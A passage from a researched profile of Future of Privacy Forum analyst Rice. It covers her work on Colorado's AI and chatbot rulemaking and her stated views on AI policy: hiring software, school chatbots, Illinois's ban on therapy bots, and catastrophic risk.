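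A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber replied that this promise was undefined and nonbinding, so companies could not plan around it. EPIC pressed for stronger rules, and its counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing. FPF filed further comments on the act after its July letter, and Rice's FPF staff page lists the announcement of those comments among her posts.

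Weiser does not appear to have published final rules by early December 2026. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance date. Davis Polk says that date depends on Weiser finishing the rules, but the act contains no such condition. Late rules might delay enforcement, though. According to Rice's chart, Weiser said before the new act passed that he would not enforce the law until rulemaking was complete.

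### Chatbots

The same rulemaking covers Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, HB 26-1263, which Polis also signed in 2026. Companies that run conversational AI services must estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to a machine, and have a protocol for messages about suicide or self-harm. They must keep the service from producing sexual content for minors or simulating emotional dependence with them. According to FPF, most duties begin on 1 January 2027, and annual reports to the attorney general begin in July.

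The second part of the July letter concerns this law and asks Weiser to clarify an exemption for services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic". A bot that tracks parcels clearly qualifies and an open-ended wellness assistant probably does not, but a tutoring program that stores information about its pupils and chats with them is harder to classify. The letter also recommends letting companies rely on the age signals that app stores will send under another new Colorado law, so they don't have to collect more data themselves.

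The section on suicide describes a conflict between safety and privacy. To notice that a user is in danger, a company has to analyse some of the most sensitive things people write, but privacy law generally favours collecting and keeping less data. Software also misses indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts more often than explicit ones. The letter therefore recommends judging companies by whether their procedures are reasonable, documented and tested, not by whether they identify every user at risk. It also suggests that lawmakers may need to limit how long companies can keep the data.

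Rice is the letter's first signatory and contact person, but the letter does not identify who wrote each part. It cites FPF's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, by Gluck and another colleague, Rafal Fryc.

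## Public speaking and stated views on AI policy

In her charts and letters, Rice explains what bills would do but seldom says what she would like to happen. Most of the opinions on AI that she has stated as her own come from a September 2025 interview with Jen Schleusner for the ESO Network, a group of podcasts for science fiction and comics fans. She has shared less of her own opinion at conferences, because she was often the moderator.

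### Conferences and panels

The interview took place at Dragon Con, a science fiction and pop culture convention in Atlanta. Rice told Schleusner that a former boss had raved about it, and that the audience's questions show her what people are worried about. She seldom deals with the general public in her work at FPF.

*2022 Schedule* (Jones, 2022) listed Rice on five panels at that year's convention. She was to moderate one on a proposed federal privacy law and speak on Facebook's decision to give up face recognition, data scraping, biased algorithms and privacy in the Marvel films. By 2025, much of her programme was about AI. *2025 Schedule* (Jones, 2025) listed her as a speaker on chatbots and privacy and on age checks for websites. She was also to moderate sessions on AI in immigration enforcement and on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images, including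 deepfakes, without consent. The organisers warned in their description that the act could lead to censorship, but Rice, as moderator, may not share that view.

Identiverse, a digital identity conference, listed Rice as a speaker in 2023, and the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, listed her as a speaker for its 2025 symposium on AI. Both listings contain only a biography, so they don't show what she said. Rice and her colleague Justine Gluck were due to lead a discussion of AI bills for the Future of Privacy Forum's advisory board in June 2025, according to the forum's *Federal and State AI Legislation and Regulation* (2025).

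On 11 June 2025 Rice moderated a panel on the states' role in AI law at FPF's annual DC Privacy Forum, which drew more than 250 people from companies, universities, civil society and government. The programme, FPF's *DC Privacy Forum 2025* (2025), described a dispute between people who think state laws fill gaps in consumer protection and people who fear that fragmented rules will harm innovation and American leadership. Her panellists came from the Center for Democracy and Technology, the American Enterprise Institute, the Business Software Alliance and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. According to FPF's *Annual DC Privacy Forum*, they agreed that transparency and accountability are important. It reports no opinion from Rice.

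She moderated another panel on 10 June 2026, with Connecticut senator James Maroney, lawyers from the attorney general's offices in Maryland and New York, and a researcher from the Institute for Law & AI, but this time no industry speaker. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF DC Privacy Forum* (2026) lists enforcement as one of the panel's subjects. Garvin (2026), in *FPF's 2026 DC Privacy Forum*, reports that the panel also discussed chatbots, children's safety and limits on data collection, but again does not quote Rice.

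### Remarks to lawyers

At a New York City Bar Association conference in spring 2025, Rice said "AI is not the Wild West," according to Privacy Daily's *AI 'Not The Wild West' But Regulatory Uncertainty Reigns, Say Lawyers* (2025). She said existing laws on credit reporting, civil rights and consumer protection still applied. The Trump administration had withdrawn much of the federal guidance on AI, and Rice thought the resulting uncertainty had encouraged states to act. She said legislators in both Republican and Democratic states were "copy and pasting" Colorado's 2024 act, and named Texas and Connecticut.

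Rice was describing bills, few of which become law. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who spoke alongside her, had counted 479 state AI bills that year, ten of which had passed. Eight of the ten came from Republican states, where the laws tended to be much narrower. Colorado's model did not spread as the speakers had expected, and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes several states scaling back or blocking AI legislation.

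Her point about federal inaction has held up better. In 2026 she gave a twenty-minute overview with Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP at a summit hosted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. In their slides, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, they noted that President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws could not override them by itself, and advised the audience not to "count on a federal uniform standard". Five states had already enacted chatbot laws that year, and they described such bills as a growing vehicle for broader AI regulation. The two speakers shared the slides, so any given line may not be hers.

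### AI bills that are really about something else

Schleusner asked what people most often misunderstand about AI legislation. Rice answered that they don't know what "AI" means. They use the term for automation that has existed for years, or for ordinary data practices, and a legislator may draft an AI bill for a problem that belongs in a privacy bill.

This advice is useful for some problems. If an app sells teenagers' locations, a ban on the sale protects them whether or not the buyer uses AI. The advice is less useful for decisions about loans or medical care. As Stauss pointed out in New York, about twenty state privacy laws let people opt out of profiling, but they often exempt health care and financial companies, which make many of the decisions that matter most. A Minnesota legislator tried to put Colorado-style rules into his privacy law and still ended up with those exemptions.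 A privacy law might therefore not cover a borrower rejected by a bank's software. Moving the issue from an AI bill to a privacy law would not help unless the legislature also narrowed the exemptions.

### Partisanship and lobbying

Rice also told Schleusner that technology policy "used to be fairly bipartisan" and that AI had become caught up in political battles. She complained that lobbyists and venture capitalists had too much influence and that practical questions, such as how a school or doctor uses AI, got too little attention.

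The voting record is more mixed than Rice's remark suggests. Two months before the interview, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Project Liberty's *The 99-1 vote that saved state AI laws* reported. The multistate group that FPF had convened was also bipartisan, according to Byte Back. But senators could vote to preserve the states' freedom to legislate while disagreeing about what the laws should require. The partisan division is much clearer on discrimination by AI, the subject of Senator Cruz's letter to FPF and one of the targets of the December 2025 order. Rice's remark describes that dispute better than AI policy as a whole.

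There is good evidence of heavy lobbying in Colorado. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025) describes "fierce lobbying by industry groups and consumer advocates" during the August 2025 special session. Representative Brianna Titone complained of pressure from Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, according to StateScoop's *The cost of delaying Colorado's AI Act*. Rice went further and suggested that the image of AI as something distant and futuristic is "almost like an intentional tactic". She did not say whose tactic it was, and the published interview does not mention that FPF gets most of its money from companies.

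### Hiring software and the 90% figure

Rice's main civil rights example was software that screens job applicants. If a program checks applicants' degrees against a list of accredited universities that omits historically Black colleges, it rejects those colleges' graduates as unqualified without considering race. The applicants may not know that software made the decision. Rice also worried about computer games that test applicants for particular traits, which can put disabled people at a disadvantage.

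She called this "a civil rights violation in practice". She is probably right about the faulty list, which an employer could hardly justify. A game is harder to judge, because the employer may be able to show that it measures something the job requires. She also attributed all these protections to the Civil Rights Act, but the main federal protection for disabled applicants is the Americans with Disabilities Act.

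Rice told Schleusner that "about 90%" of Fortune 500 companies use AI in employment screening, prefacing the figure with "I want to say" and giving no source. Charlotte Burrows, who in January 2023 chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, gave a similar and widely repeated figure of up to 99%. But Burrows was counting companies that used any automated tool to screen or rank candidates. That would include a filter that discards every résumé without a certain keyword, which is the ordinary automation Rice had just complained about people calling AI.

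Her 90% figure is therefore plausible for automated screening and unproven for AI in a stricter sense, though the use of AI has probably grown since 2023. Her argument does not depend on the number, because a simple filter can discriminate as badly as a sophisticated model, and rejected applicants don't see either one.

### School chatbots and the Illinois therapy law

Rice was most surprised by the use of AI in schools, which she said were replacing counsellors with chatbots as their funding fell. She said much of the software was not designed for children's mental health, and she doubted that clinicians had always been involved in making it. She added that the contracts often left the school, rather than the vendor, with most of the liability.

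She named no school, vendor or contract, so it is hard to know how common this is. The legal risk is real, but a contract between a school and a vendor mainly decides which of them pays. It does not by itself stop an injured pupil from suing the vendor. If the school promises in the contract to cover the vendor's losses, a small district could end up paying for both.

Rice welcomed a new Illinois law that "bans AI therapy bots, essentially", calling it "a large step in the right direction". The law is HB 1806, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in August 2025. It forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

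Therapists in Illinois can still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent to use it on recorded or transcribed sessions. They cannot let it make therapeutic decisions independently, detect emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Gluck and Fryc describe many mental health chatbot bills as attempts to stop AI from providing therapy without licensed oversight. Illinois is stricter because it bars a bot from conducting therapy even under a therapist's supervision.

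Rice's "essentially" matters because the act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. A school could not lawfully replace its counsellor with a therapy bot, but a vendor that sold it a "wellness companion" for talking about exam stress would probably argue that the act did not apply. Pupils might use both products in much the same way. The 2026 slides describe the law more cautiously, listing it under "Limitations / bans".

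Her praise for the law was a personal opinion, since the Future of Privacy Forum "does not typically support or oppose particular bills".

### "Move slowly and purposefully"

Schleusner asked for one golden rule for AI developers, and Rice answered, "Move slowly and purposefully." She said that companies trying to win the AI race do not stop to consider the risks, or whether a particular task should involve AI at all.

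Rice had been more optimistic about this idea in *Colorado Makes History with the Nation's First Comprehensive AI Act* (2024). She wrote that the days of "move fast and break things" were ending, in a passage quoted by HOLO's *Tech Policy Researcher Encouraged by Passing of Colorado AI Act* (2024), and she expected pressure from the FTC and state attorneys general to bring comprehensive regulation. Sixteen months later, the federal government was moving the other way and Colorado had postponed its act, so she was recommending that developers adopt the caution she had once expected regulators to impose.

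The usual objection to slowing AI development is that delay can also do harm. Governor Polis raised this kind of concern about the 2024 act, warning that "a complex compliance regime" might slow economic growth, according to the University of Denver. At FPF's 2026 forum, Taylor Stockton, the Labor Department's chief innovation officer, urged people to give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks, Garvin reported. Rice herself told Schleusner that AI could help with climate change by combining knowledge from many specialist fields. If she is right, slower development could also slow progress on climate change.

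Other critics worry more about foreign competitors. According to Hayek, in *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations*, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military and surveillance purposes. On this view, an American company that slows down lets less scrupulous rivals catch up.

How far these objections apply depends on what Rice wants to slow. A school district that spends a year testing a counselling chatbot gives no advantage to a foreign military, though some pupils may wait longer for help. A laboratory that delays its most capable model might fall behind. Her explanation covers both the pace of development and where AI is used, and she proposed no pause or legal limit that would clarify what she wants to slow. The rule is her own, not FPF policy.

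### Catastrophic risk

Rice has said very little about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Her clearest remark came when Schleusner asked for the most exaggerated portrayal of AI in popular culture. Rice said that a couple of years earlier she would have chosen Ultron, the murderous robot in the Avengers films, but AI was advancing so quickly that such stories had become harder to dismiss. "We're nowhere near 'Skynet' levels," she said, referring to the computer network that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, but she added that the pace of development raised doubts about how far off such a system is.

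Taken as a whole, that answer is hard to read as either dismissing the danger or saying it is close. She was replying briefly to a light question and gave no probability or timescale.

Her 2026 slides with Zweifel-Keegan cover the California and New York laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The slides list developers' duties to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but contain no assessment of whether those duties are adequate. Rice has complained that people imagine AI as distant and futuristic and neglect its present uses, such as rejecting job applicants and counselling children. This does not imply that she thinks the more distant dangers are imaginary.
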